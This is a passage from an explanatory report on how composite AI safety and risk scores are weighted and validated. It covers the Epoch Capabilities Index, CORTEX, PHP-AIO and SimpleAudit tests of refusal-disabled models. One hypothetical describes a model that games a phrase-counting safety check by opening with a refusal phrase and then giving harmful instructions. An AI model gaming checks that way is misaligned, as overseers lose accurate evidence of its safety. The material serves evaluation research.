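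Kearns studied capabilities, so his result doesn't transfer directly to safety, but the same problem could arise there. Gringras cites work by Richard Ren and colleagues that found strong correlations between safety benchmarks and general capability, so a factor that looks like safety might mostly reflect how capable a model is. Researchers could test this by checking whether the factor predicts safe behaviour among models of equal capability.

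### Ranking for a stated purpose

A score that combines several quantities can still rank models for a stated purpose, as Stewart and colleagues accept. A company choosing a model for a customer helpline might decide that one harmful reply is as bad as twenty needless refusals, and rank the candidates by a weighted total. But a higher total wouldn't prove that a model gives fewer harmful replies.

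The purpose also changes what counts as error. Gringras treats his four benchmarks as a sample of the many he could have used, so a model that does well on bias and badly on sycophancy makes its average less reliable. For a buyer who cares about exactly those four benchmarks, the same pattern is a real feature of the model, so the model-by-benchmark variance moves from the error into the numerator of G. Gringras's published figures imply that this adds about 0.0017 to the 0.0007 already there, out of a total of roughly 0.0027, which raises G from 0.25 to nearly 0.9.

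That estimate is also based on only five models and depends heavily on Opus, so it is very uncertain. It applies only to a buyer who cares about the average of those four benchmarks. Gringras did not test whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so someone worried about those risks would have no reason to expect the same ranking.

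## Are weights from data or experts better than weights picked by hand?

Assessors who would rather not pick weights themselves can calculate them from data or get them from a panel of experts. Corrente and colleagues note that decades of work on composite indicators have produced no consensus on the best method. One reason is that the methods optimise different things:

| Method | What it optimises | Input | Output | Characteristic failure |
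|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Nothing | A list of indicators | A plain average | Topics with more indicators count for more |
| Principal components | The spread of the composite scores | Correlations between indicators | The weights that separate the systems most | High weights go to indicators that move together, whether or not they matter for risk |
| Factor or item-response estimates | Fit to the observed test results | Results of many systems on many tests | An estimate of the quantity the tests share | The shared quantity may not be the one in the score's name |
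| Regression on an outcome | Prediction of the outcome | Indicators and a record of harm | The expected change in harm per point | There is too little harm on record |
| Expert elicitation | Agreement with the experts' answers | Judgements or forecasts | Weights, or a pooled forecast | Experts rate importance when the formula needs an exchange rate |

Corrente and colleagues class equal weights as objective, along with the statistical methods, but equal weights use no data and depend on how an index's designers divide up the subject. For example, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gave equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a*, 2026). If the company had split programming into two categories, programming's share would have risen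 from 25% to 40%, and the weights would still have been equal.

### Weights from correlations

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum with the largest variance. The indicators usually have equal variance to start with. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance.

Principal component analysis can give a variable no weight just because it is uncorrelated with the others. In Paruolo and colleagues' example of a university dean, teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The first principal component gives teaching and administration equal weights and publications a weight of zero, because that combination has a variance of 1.7, compared with 1 for publications alone. A dean who adopted these weights would stop rewarding research.

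The method gives HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard weights in the ratio 0.34 to 0.35 to −0.32 when applied to the correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between them. The resulting composite accounts for 85% of the variance in the three benchmarks, but it measures strictness, just as the average does when OR-Bench-Hard is reversed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor and item-response models also use the way results vary together, but they estimate a latent quantity with an explicit measurement model. The best-known AI example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote. The method applies the two-parameter model from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of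 single questions:

$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C_m is the AI model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A weighted sum would need some way to fill in the missing scores. The item-response model doesn't need them if enough AI models have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks, because their scores show how much harder the newer benchmarks are. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

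According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now covers 41 benchmarks and uses a Bayesian version of the statistical model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, an AI model's expected score rises from 25% at 140 on the index to 72% at 150. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it rises from 39% to 59%.

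How much a result on one of these benchmarks affects a model's capability estimate depends on the benchmark's slope, its noise and how close its difficulty is to the model's capability, not on weights that someone assigned. For a model with a capability near 145, a result on ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as an equally noisy result on WeirdML, because the influence grows with the square of the slope.

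The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It therefore makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores do have a meaning within the statistical model, where ten extra points multiply an AI model's odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML, whatever its starting score.

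Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the assumed shape of the curves relating scores to benchmark results. Stretching the upper part of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would leave the predictions unchanged, so the benchmark results can't show that the two rises are equal.

An outside measure gives the scale some support. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the combined capability estimate accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the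 time horizon. The combined estimate therefore carries information that most single benchmarks lack, although time horizons are also based on test performance, mostly on software tasks.

None of this shows what C is. If the 38 tests measured flattery, the equation would have the same form and C would be a tendency to flatter. C is called "capability" because of what the tests contain, and Ho and colleagues say their selection of tests is probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. They also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models do better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Greg Burnham's separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second component that he called "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

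Estimating the weights doesn't remove double counting either. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the model would count them as two benchmarks, in effect doubling the weight of the same questions. Ho and colleagues suggest that practitioners could give more weight to the benchmarks they find most reliable or relevant, which would reintroduce hand-picked weights.

Epoch AI presents the index as a measure of general capability, not risk. It also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. A model trained mainly for virology could therefore score below an ordinary chatbot and still be more useful to someone making a biological weapon.

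### Regression on harm

Regression on harm is the method most directly relevant to a risk score because it finds the weights that best predict an observed outcome, such as serious incidents per year. With enough incident records, regression could replace the exchange rate in the A and B example, 125,000 users per hazardous task, with one based on how often systems cause harm.

Developers can test weights against outcomes when the harm is frequent. A company whose chatbot handles a million conversations a month can record which replies lead to complaints or refunds, and test whether its weighted score predicts them in later months. Dawes showed that equal weights may do as well as fitted ones on new cases, but the company needs outcome data to check whether they do.

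Rare harms produce too little data to estimate weights reliably. Suppose 100 systems are in use, with an average 1% chance each of a serious incident per year, and half of them have a weakness that doubles the risk. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 70 incidents, or 70 years of records. With 1,000 systems it would take seven years, by which time developers would have replaced most of them. Estimating weights for several indicators, most of which have smaller effects, would take even longer.

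If a type of harm has never occurred, the outcome is zero for every system, so the best-fitting weights are all zero. A lack of incidents is also only weak evidence of safety. A system with a 1% annual risk has about a 5% chance of running for 300 years without an incident, so 300 incident-free system-years can't rule out a risk of that size.

Assessors can use a more common outcome instead, such as reported near misses, but the weights will then partly reflect who reports them. Precautions can also distort the weights. If developers restrict access to their most dangerous models, those models may cause fewer incidents than weaker ones. A regression on incident records could then give dangerous capability a negative weight, even though that capability would increase harm if access were open.

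### Asking experts for weights

When assessors have no outcome data, they can ask experts for weights. One quick method is budget allocation, in which experts divide 100 tokens among the components. Paruolo and colleagues criticise this method because experts never have to state how much of one component they would trade for a given amount of another.

Pairwise comparison, as used in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, breaks the task into smaller judgements. Suppose an expert says that capability is twice as important as safeguards and four times as important as exposure. This implies that safeguards are twice as important as exposure, which gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the expert instead says that safeguards are three times as important as exposure, the answers are inconsistent. The method then calculates compromise weights, here 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12, and measures how inconsistent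 the answers were. It has the same problem as the tokens, though, because "twice as important" doesn't specify an exchange rate.

Conjoint analysis comes closer to measuring the trade-offs that the weights in a sum represent. Experts compare whole systems, for example one with high capability and strong safeguards and another with lower capability and weak safeguards, and say which is riskier. Their choices imply how much of one component they would accept in exchange for another. But if the experts are wrong about what causes harm, the weights will reproduce their mistake.

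### Cooke's performance weighting

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, tests experts before using their forecasts. Its weights apply to experts, not to indicators. An assessor could ask the experts how many serious incidents they expect from systems with different capabilities and safeguards, pool the answers using Cooke's weights, and derive the indicator weights from the pooled forecast.

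The experts first answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. For each one, an expert usually gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. This creates four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The method compares these probabilities, p_k, with the observed shares, s_k, over N questions:

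$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions.

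The calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026) argues in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that they often aren't. One study asked for the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. A single worldwide surge would have made an expert's estimates too low for many regions at once. Calleo's correction divides T by a "design effect". With a design effect of 2, twenty related questions carry as much information as ten independent ones.

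Three invented experts who each answer 20 seed questions show how much this matters:

| True values in the four ranges | Score if the questions are independent | Score with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

The usual calculation gives the expert in the middle row about 17 times the calibration score of the expert in the last row, because of two questions. After the correction, the ratio is about 4.

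Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts. On the usual calculation, 75.1% of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if all were well calibrated and the questions were independent. Correcting for related questions lowers the share to 61.1% with a design effect of 1.5 and 52.5% with a design effect of 2. Calleo assumed these values for all 45 studies because most don't record how the questions are related. In three studies that do, 18 to 21 questions appear to carry as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though these estimates depend on how the correction models the relationships.

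Dependence explains some of the low scores but probably not most of them. In the study that asked about terrorist attacks, all 15 experts with complete answers scored below 0.001 before the main correction, and only one came close to 0.05 after it.

The correction changes the pooled forecasts less than the scores, since a score that is too harsh on every expert can still give more weight to the better ones. With a design effect of 2, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 20 of the 45 studies, but the expert with the most weight changed in only four. The correction also did not improve forecasts in Calleo's simulations. In a panel where half the experts were poorly calibrated and the questions were strongly related, the original weights without a cut-off reduced forecast error by 17% compared with equal weights, and the corrected weights by 14%. With the optimised cut-off,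 the reductions were 4% and 2%.

Seed questions can test experts' factual forecasts, such as how many incidents a type of system will cause, but not their views about how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful reply, because no later event will show which number is right. Even for forecasts, experts who predict common incidents well may not be good at predicting catastrophes of a kind that has never happened.

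### A documented choice of weights

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, provide an unusually well-documented set of weights. Their protocol, PHP-AIO, comes from the AI lab of the bank Santander and assesses whether an organisation should automate a job. It scores four risks from 0 to 1 and combines them using weights that the lab's experts agreed on in early 2026:

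| Risk | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of tacit knowledge | 0.30 | Effectively irreversible |
| Reduced resilience | 0.25 | Recoverable, but at high cost |
| Regulatory exposure | 0.30 | Effectively irreversible |
| Loss of trust | 0.15 | Most recoverable, over three to five years, and partly counted under regulatory exposure |

The protocol also limits how much low scores on some risks can offset a high score on another. A score of 0.70 or more on any risk rules out full automation. The composite is used only for jobs that score below 0.70 on every risk. If the composite is 0.60 or more, a human has to supervise the AI system.

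Publishing the reasons lets readers outside the lab check them against the rest of the protocol and find inconsistencies. For example, the explanation of the weights treats regulatory exposure as irreversible and lost resilience as recoverable. The explanation of the gates nearly reverses this by grouping resilience with the irreversible risks and handling regulatory exposure through human supervision.

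The reasons support at most an order of priority. They don't explain why knowledge should count exactly twice as much as trust, or why the gap between knowledge and resilience is 0.05. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call the order an editorial choice and say they did not optimise the numbers against ground-truth data. They also haven't measured whether two analysts would give the same job the same inputs. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet.

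The four worked examples from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues don't test the weights. Gates determine the outcome of three. The fourth, invoice entry, has risk scores of 0.00, 0.23, 0.07 and 0.13, so no set of weights could bring its composite above 0.23, well below the 0.60 threshold. The researchers say they calibrated that threshold against these examples, but any threshold above 0.10 would have given the same four decisions.

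The weights change the outcome for a job that scores 0.68 for knowledge, 0.60 for resilience, 0.68 for regulation and 0.40 for trust. The job passes every gate, but its composite is 0.62, so the protocol requires supervision. With equal weights, the composite would be 0.59 and the organisation could automate the job fully.

### The case for hand-picked weights

The main advantage of hand-picked weights, such as those in PHP-AIO, is that people can argue with them. A bank that thinks lost trust is harder to repair can raise the 0.15 weight and see which decisions change. The protocol requires a dated and signed record of every change, which makes it harder to adjust the weights quietly until they give the desired answer. A critic of principal component weights can dispute the data or the choice of method, but not the reason for an individual weight, because no one chose it.

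Hand-picked weights are also stable. Epoch AI notes that a model's index value may shift slightly when new results for other models arrive, even if the model's own results haven't changed. That is acceptable in a research index, but it would be harder to defend to a company that failed an inspection threshold because a competitor had published new benchmark results. Fixed weights avoid this problem, provided that the normalisation doesn't depend on other models' results either.

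Stability is a drawback when a weight depends on a factual assumption that turns out to be wrong. A bank can decide how much it minds losing expertise, but how often lost expertise leads to serious failures is a question of fact. If the bank's records show a different rate from the one it assumed, it should change its weights.

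## What does it show that a score was built and tested correctly?

Santander's AI lab wanted its automation protocol to catch jobs that combine several moderate risks without a severe one. In an example from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, a job that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate, but the protocol still requires human supervision because of the job's composite score. The protocol works as its designers intended, but no calculation with it can show whether jobs like this one go wrong more often without supervision.

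A score has design correctness if it computes the formula its authors published and behaves as they intended. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. It can also apply to a study whose methods can isolate the effect in question.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new safeguard lowers a model's risk score. It randomly assigns each test request to a version with the safeguard or a control version without it, so that neither gets the easier requests. The control shows what the score would have been without the safeguard. The graders are blinded, meaning they don't know which version wrote a reply. The company registers its plan in advance so it can't pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. For a composite, the plan should include the weights. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends publishing the weights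 before the evaluation and testing how much plausible alternatives would change the result.

If the company does all this and the score falls by more than chance would explain, it can conclude that the safeguard caused the fall, but the company still doesn't know what the score measures. If the score mostly reflects how firmly a model words its refusals, the trial has shown that the safeguard makes refusals firmer.

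### From working code to predicted harm

People make several different claims when they say that a score "works", and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the score | A way to test it | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The code is right | Recalculate some scores by hand | The published numbers follow from the published formula |
| It moves in the intended direction | Change one input at a time | The formula expresses its authors' intentions |
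| It separates cases built to differ | Score a model with and without its safeguards | The score responds to that particular difference |
| It repeats across runs and raters | Repeat the test with new samples and other graders | Differences well above the rerun error aren't noise |
| It agrees with independent measures | Compare it with a measure that uses other data and methods | The two probably reflect something in common |
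| It predicts outcomes | Compare earlier scores with later harm | The score carries information about that harm, for similar systems |

A score can have the first four properties without measuring risk. For example, a program might count phrases such as "I can't help with that" in a model's replies to harmful requests. The code is easy to get right, and the count rises when the model refuses more often. The count separates an ordinary model from a copy retrained never to refuse. It is nearly the same each time the test is run, and human raters would count the same phrases. But a model that opens every reply with one of these phrases and then gives the harmful instructions would get a perfect safety score.

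Comparing the program's counts with expert judgements of whether the replies would help an attacker could reveal the problem. The experts would have to work separately, because agreement between two scores means little when they share evidence, as the AI Safety Index and the SaferAI ratings partly do.

### Simulations that can't fail

Simulated tests often seem to show more than they do. Suppose an analyst simulates a safeguard that lowers system A's dangerous capability from 80 to 50. Capability has a weight of 0.5, so the composite falls by 15 points, from 56 to 41. It would fall by 15 whatever the safeguard did in practice, because the analyst supplied both the 30-point reduction and the 0.5 weight.

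Adding randomness doesn't help. The analyst could draw the size of the reduction from anywhere between 25 and 35 points and repeat the calculation 10,000 times. The average fall in the score would be almost exactly 15, with a tiny standard error and a highly significant test result. The analyst could make the result look even stronger just by choosing to do more runs.

Such a simulation can help find mistakes. If the composite fell by 9 points, for example, the code would probably be applying the safeguards' weight of 0.3 to capability. A simulation also helps when a formula is so complicated that people can't see what its assumptions imply. But to learn whether the safeguard works, the testers would have to apply it to the real system and repeat the 200 hazardous tasks. System A might still complete 160 of them. The simulation can't test the safeguard because it rules out that result.

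### What goes into CORTEX

CORTEX, which scores vulnerabilities of deployed AI systems, comes with a formula, a scorecard for 29 groups of vulnerabilities, and simulations. Muhammad and colleagues call it empirically grounded. How far that is true depends on which inputs they observed and which they assumed.

With the default weights, the score is

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,U + 0.15\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,T + 0.10\,E + 0.15\,R$$

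U combines likelihood (L) and impact (I), each on a scale from 0 to 5:

$$U = 1 - e^{-3 \times L \times I/25}$$

The other five terms, called modifiers, describe the setting. The scorecard and the simulations both use values for a general-purpose chatbot:

| Input | Weight | Value | Standard deviation in the simulation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.35, jointly with impact | 0 to 5 | Varies by up to 10% either way | Incident counts, which the team sorted by hand |
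| Impact | 0.35, jointly with likelihood | 2 to 5 | Varies by up to 10% either way | The team's own scale |
| Context (C) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.03 | Assigned |
| Governance tier (G) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.02 | Assigned |
| Technical exposure (T) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Assigned |
| Environmental exposure (E) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.03 | Assigned |
| Residual risk (R) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.04 | Assigned |

Only the incident counts are observations. Muhammad and colleagues say they sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, into the 29 groups, but the published counts add up to 624. The counts reflect what people report, as the team acknowledges, and don't show how often a failure occurs per system in use. Under the rule for turning counts into likelihoods, the seven groups in the top quarter should get a 5, but only three have a 5 in the scorecard.

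The modifiers are the same for all 29 groups, so they add 0.4375 to every score. The order of the groups therefore depends only on likelihood times impact, not on the context that CORTEX is supposed to capture. Two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438, more than half the highest score (0.770, for discriminatory outcomes). CORTEX has five risk tiers, but a chatbot's vulnerabilities can never fall into "critical", which starts at 0.85, or "minimal", which ends at 0.30.

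The formula's designers want combinations of high likelihood and high impact to raise the score disproportionately, but it does the opposite because the curve for U flattens as it rises. Increasing likelihood times impact from 5 to 10 adds 0.087 to the score, while increasing it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014. Oddly, the risk score also rises when an organisation moves from documented procedures to externally audited ones, because this increases G, the governance term.

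### What the CORTEX simulations can show

A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Muhammad and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of inputs for each of ten vulnerabilities, using the spreads in the table. They report standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.015 for the scores.

Most of this spread comes from the standard deviations the team assumed for the modifiers. Each modifier contributes its weight times its assumed standard deviation, which gives 0.0045, 0.0030, 0.0050, 0.0030 and 0.0060. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.010, with likelihood and impact held fixed. If the team had assumed standard deviations twice as large, the modifiers would have contributed 0.020.

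The 90th percentile score for discriminatory outcomes is 0.783, compared with a median of 0.769. The 0.783 is the score that results when the assumed inputs are fairly high. Muhammad and colleagues describe such percentiles as a guide to tail risk, the plausible worst cases, but this score doesn't measure how much harm the worst discriminatory systems do. The simulation also holds the weights and the shape of the curve fixed, so it doesn't account for uncertainty in either.

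Several of the reported results can't follow from the published formula. For example, the risk of failing to escalate a problem to a human and the risk of missing audit trails have identical inputs, with a likelihood of 1, an impact of 3 and the same modifiers. Their standard deviations should therefore differ only by chance, and with 1,000 draws that difference would rarely exceed about 0.001, but the reported values are 0.0150 and 0.0113.

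The paper also reports that different vulnerabilities are sensitive to different modifiers, with prompt injection responding most to technical exposure and context, and users' overtrust in an interface responding to context and governance. But in a weighted sum, raising the context value by 0.1 adds the same 0.015 to every vulnerability's score. For missing audit trails, the paper reports that lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs, but the formula would lower it by 0.0075. Perhaps the code differs from the formula, or the commentary doesn't describe the runs. Either way, CORTEX fails the most basic check, because its published results don't follow from its published formula.

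Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that impact scores rely heavily on expert judgement, that the simulation doesn't fully carry through the uncertainty in subjective modifier values, and that CORTEX is a scaffold, not a final answer. The simulation runs can show how much a score changes when its inputs vary by assumed amounts, but they provide no evidence that a vulnerability with a higher score causes more harm.

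### SimpleAudit and models built to differ

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) test their score on real models whose results could have come out differently. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is for organisations that have to choose between models but have no suitable safety benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency that needs a chatbot for public services.

Each test uses three language models. The auditor writes messages as a user, the target replies, and the judge grades the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The score is the average grade over all scenarios, rescaled to 0 to 100. The tool also reports the share of critical failures, because the average can be high despite them.

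The validation tested Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in its normal form and in an "abliterated" form, where the model's refusals had been disabled by altering its internal workings. The two forms are meant to have the same capabilities, so a safety score should differ between them. The team used eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and legal questions, and ran each combination of models ten times.

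The score separated the two forms well. With a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as both auditor and judge, a randomly chosen run of the normal form outscored a randomly chosen run of the altered form 100%, 98% and 100% of the time for the three sizes. The lowest figure for any combination of the two larger auditors and judges was 89% (95% interval 71% to 100%).

Gautam and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the target and how much from the auditor and judge. They used partial η², which for each factor is

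$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

SS, the sum of squares, measures the variation due to the factor or, for the residual, the variation that none of the three factors explains. The results were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, which don't have to add up to 1 because each has a different denominator. Converted back into sums of squares, the target's variation was about 1.5 times that of the auditor and judge together. For the normal models alone, the values were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, and the ratio was about 1.2. The target affects the scores most, but changing the auditor or judge can still change them a lot.

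A stronger auditor isn't necessarily better. With GPT-5 as auditor, the normal models' scores were so close that the differences between them disappeared. The judge, however, has to be good enough. The 4-billion-parameter judge passed or marked as low severity 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 graded as high or critical. The two largest local judges did this about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time.

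The evidence on repeatability is weaker than it looks. The team drew subsets of the ten runs and measured how far each subset's average was from the average of all ten. For the normal models, the typical distance fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and the team concluded that ten runs determine a score to within about one point. But leaving out one run moves the ten-run average by one ninth of that run's distance from it, so a typical distance of 8.3 for single runs always gives 8.3 ÷ 9 = 0.92 for nine. If single runs vary normally, a ten-run average for one scenario typically differs from the scenario's long-run average by nearly 3 points. A second set of ten runs would have tested repeatability directly.

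### What passing these tests leaves open

Gautam and colleagues say that their tests don't prove construct validity for a deployment domain, and in particular don't prove that the score reflects real-world safety in Norway's public sector. They claim only that the score responds to the target's behaviour and not just to noise or the testing apparatus. Local experts still have to judge whether the scenarios cover the dangers that matter.

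Comparing normal and altered models is also a narrow test. The altered models differ in their refusals, so the phrase-counting program would probably separate them just as well. A score could pass this test and still miss false medical advice, leaks of personal data or anything else unrelated to refusing.

The same tests on Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding unexpected behaviour in models, show that a score can be stable without measuring what it is named for. Petri's judge rates each conversation on 38 dimensions. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" were stable across reruns, and the target model explained about half of their variance (η² ≈ 0.5), compared with less than 3% each for the auditor and the judge. But the scores separated normal from altered models 83%, 39% and 54% of the time at the three model sizes, where chance is 50%. They varied with model size instead. Thirteen other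 dimensions were perfectly repeatable because they never registered anything.

A dimension called "needs attention" passed all three tests, although Petri's developers had included it as a distractor and not as a measure to use. So a score can pass the tests even if nobody designed it to measure safety. The tests still have some value, since they rejected "unprompted bizarre behaviour". Gautam and colleagues propose testing their method next with deliberately bad scores and comparisons with human judgement.

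The choice of scenarios can matter more than any of this. With the same judge, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6 points above Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size on the Norwegian scenarios and 60 points above it on the English ones. Both results could repeat perfectly if the tests were rerun. The judge was also a Qwen model, and language models are known to favour text like their own, so part of either gap could also come from the judge.

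SimpleAudit's users can therefore make comparisons under stated conditions. In one example, the 27-billion-parameter version of a model called Borealis scored 6.0 points higher than the matching Gemma model over 36 Norwegian scenarios, and its critical failure rate was 7.5 percentage points lower. In the language category, however, its critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher. An agency could use these results to decide which conversations its experts should read first, but not to certify Borealis as safe, which Gautam and colleagues explicitly rule out.

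### Weights chosen for their spread

Some authors defend their weights by pointing out that the resulting scores are far apart. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, does this for a score outside AI risk. Companies often test a change to a website on some of their users and judge it by an early sign, such as clicks, because the outcome they care about takes months to appear. PROXIMA rates how reliable such early signs are:

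$$R = 0.6\,C + 0.2\,D + 0.2\,(1 - F)$$

C is the correlation between the early and long-term effects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F is the share of user groups in which the early effect has the wrong sign.

Amudala justifies the weights partly by the spread they produce between good and bad signs, but they do badly by that criterion on advertising data. The best sign scores 0.80 and the worst 0.35, whereas D alone gives them 1.00 and 0.00. Five of the six alternative sets of weights in the paper's main comparison would produce a wider gap on these data.

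The criterion doesn't test validity, because anyone can widen the gaps between scores by giving more weight to whichever component varies most. In an AI risk score, a large weight on exposure would put a popular chatbot well above a research prototype, even if the prototype were far more dangerous. Amudala acknowledges that the weights are heuristic and suggests learning them from data.

PROXIMA has long-term outcomes to check against, which most AI risk scores lack. The best early signs led to the right launch decision in all 50 simulated experiments on the advertising data and in 29 of 30 on data from a video service. However, those signs favoured launching every time, so a rule of always launching would have done equally well. The test needed more experiments in which launching was a mistake.

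### Why the checks are still worth doing

Failing a design check is usually more informative than passing one, because a clear failure can rule out a score without years of incident records. Most of these checks also take little work. For example, a reader needs only the published tables to find that two CORTEX vulnerabilities with identical inputs have different spreads.

Later evidence is also hard to interpret if the score's reliability hasn't been measured. Suppose a latent quantity correlates at 0.6 with future incidents, and a score measures it with a reliability of 0.47, as in the earlier example with badly chosen weights. If the measurement errors are unrelated to incidents, the score will correlate with incidents at only 0.6 × √0.47 = 0.41. An assessor who has only that correlation can't tell whether the quantity is a poor predictor or the score is a poor measure of it.

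Mistakes in the scoring process can mislead in the same way. An agency that used the smallest judge in SimpleAudit might find no relationship between its scores and later complaints, and conclude that its scenarios were irrelevant. But the scenarios may have been fine, and the scores may have failed because the judge missed nearly half of the serious failures.

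## What does a difference in the score say about the size of an effect?

Effect-size evidence shows the size of a difference in something people care about, such as the number of harmful replies a chatbot gives. A composite score can pass every design check without providing this evidence, because a change in the score depends on the weights as well as on what changed in the world.

### How component effects combine

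Suppose a company hosts 4,000 customised chatbots and adds a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half. Testers measure how often each chatbot refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. They express both rates in standard deviations, using the spread among chatbots without the safeguard. The safeguard raises the refusal rate for harmful requests by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers the answer rate for harmless ones by 0.25.

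The effect on a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the effects on its components:

$$\text{effect on } C = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_K\delta_K = w'\delta$$

Here δ_k is the effect on component k, and w'δ is shorthand for the whole sum. Researchers often divide the result by the standard deviation of the composite, which gives the standardised effect:

$$d = \frac{w'\delta}{\sqrt{w'\Sigma w}}$$

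Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the components' variances and covariances. For two components that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at r, w'Σw equals w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r.

If the two rates are uncorrelated and the company weights them 0.6 and 0.4, the effect on the composite is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.20. The composite's standard deviation is √(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.72, so the standardised effect is 0.20 ÷ 0.72 = 0.28. Other weights give other answers:

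| Weight on refusing harmful requests | Weight on answering harmless ones | Effect on the composite | Standardised effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.28 | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

The safeguard improves the score when the first weight is above one third and worsens it when the weight is below one third. The results in the first and last rows are statistically significant in opposite directions, although both come from the same 4,000 chatbots.

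The standardised effect also depends on the correlation between components. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones correlate at around −0.7 across language models. With that correlation and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the standardised effect would be 0.47 instead of 0.28, although the safeguard's effect on each component is unchanged. The composite varies less between chatbots when its components offset each other, so the same change is larger relative to that variation.

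A sound experiment of this kind shows that the safeguard changed this particular weighted sum by a certain amount. It doesn't show how much the risk changed, even if the p-value is small or the interval is narrow. Registering the weights in advance doesn't solve this problem, because the company could just as well have registered 0.25 and 0.75.

Randomisation also can't correct for a treatment that changes how the indicators respond. As Kuzushima explains in *10 Things to Know About Indices*, a guide for experimenters, the measured difference between two groups is the true effect plus any difference in their average measurement error. If the safeguard only added phrases that the scoring program counts as refusals, the measured effect would be too large no matter how many chatbots the experiment included.

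### Indices that hide their weights

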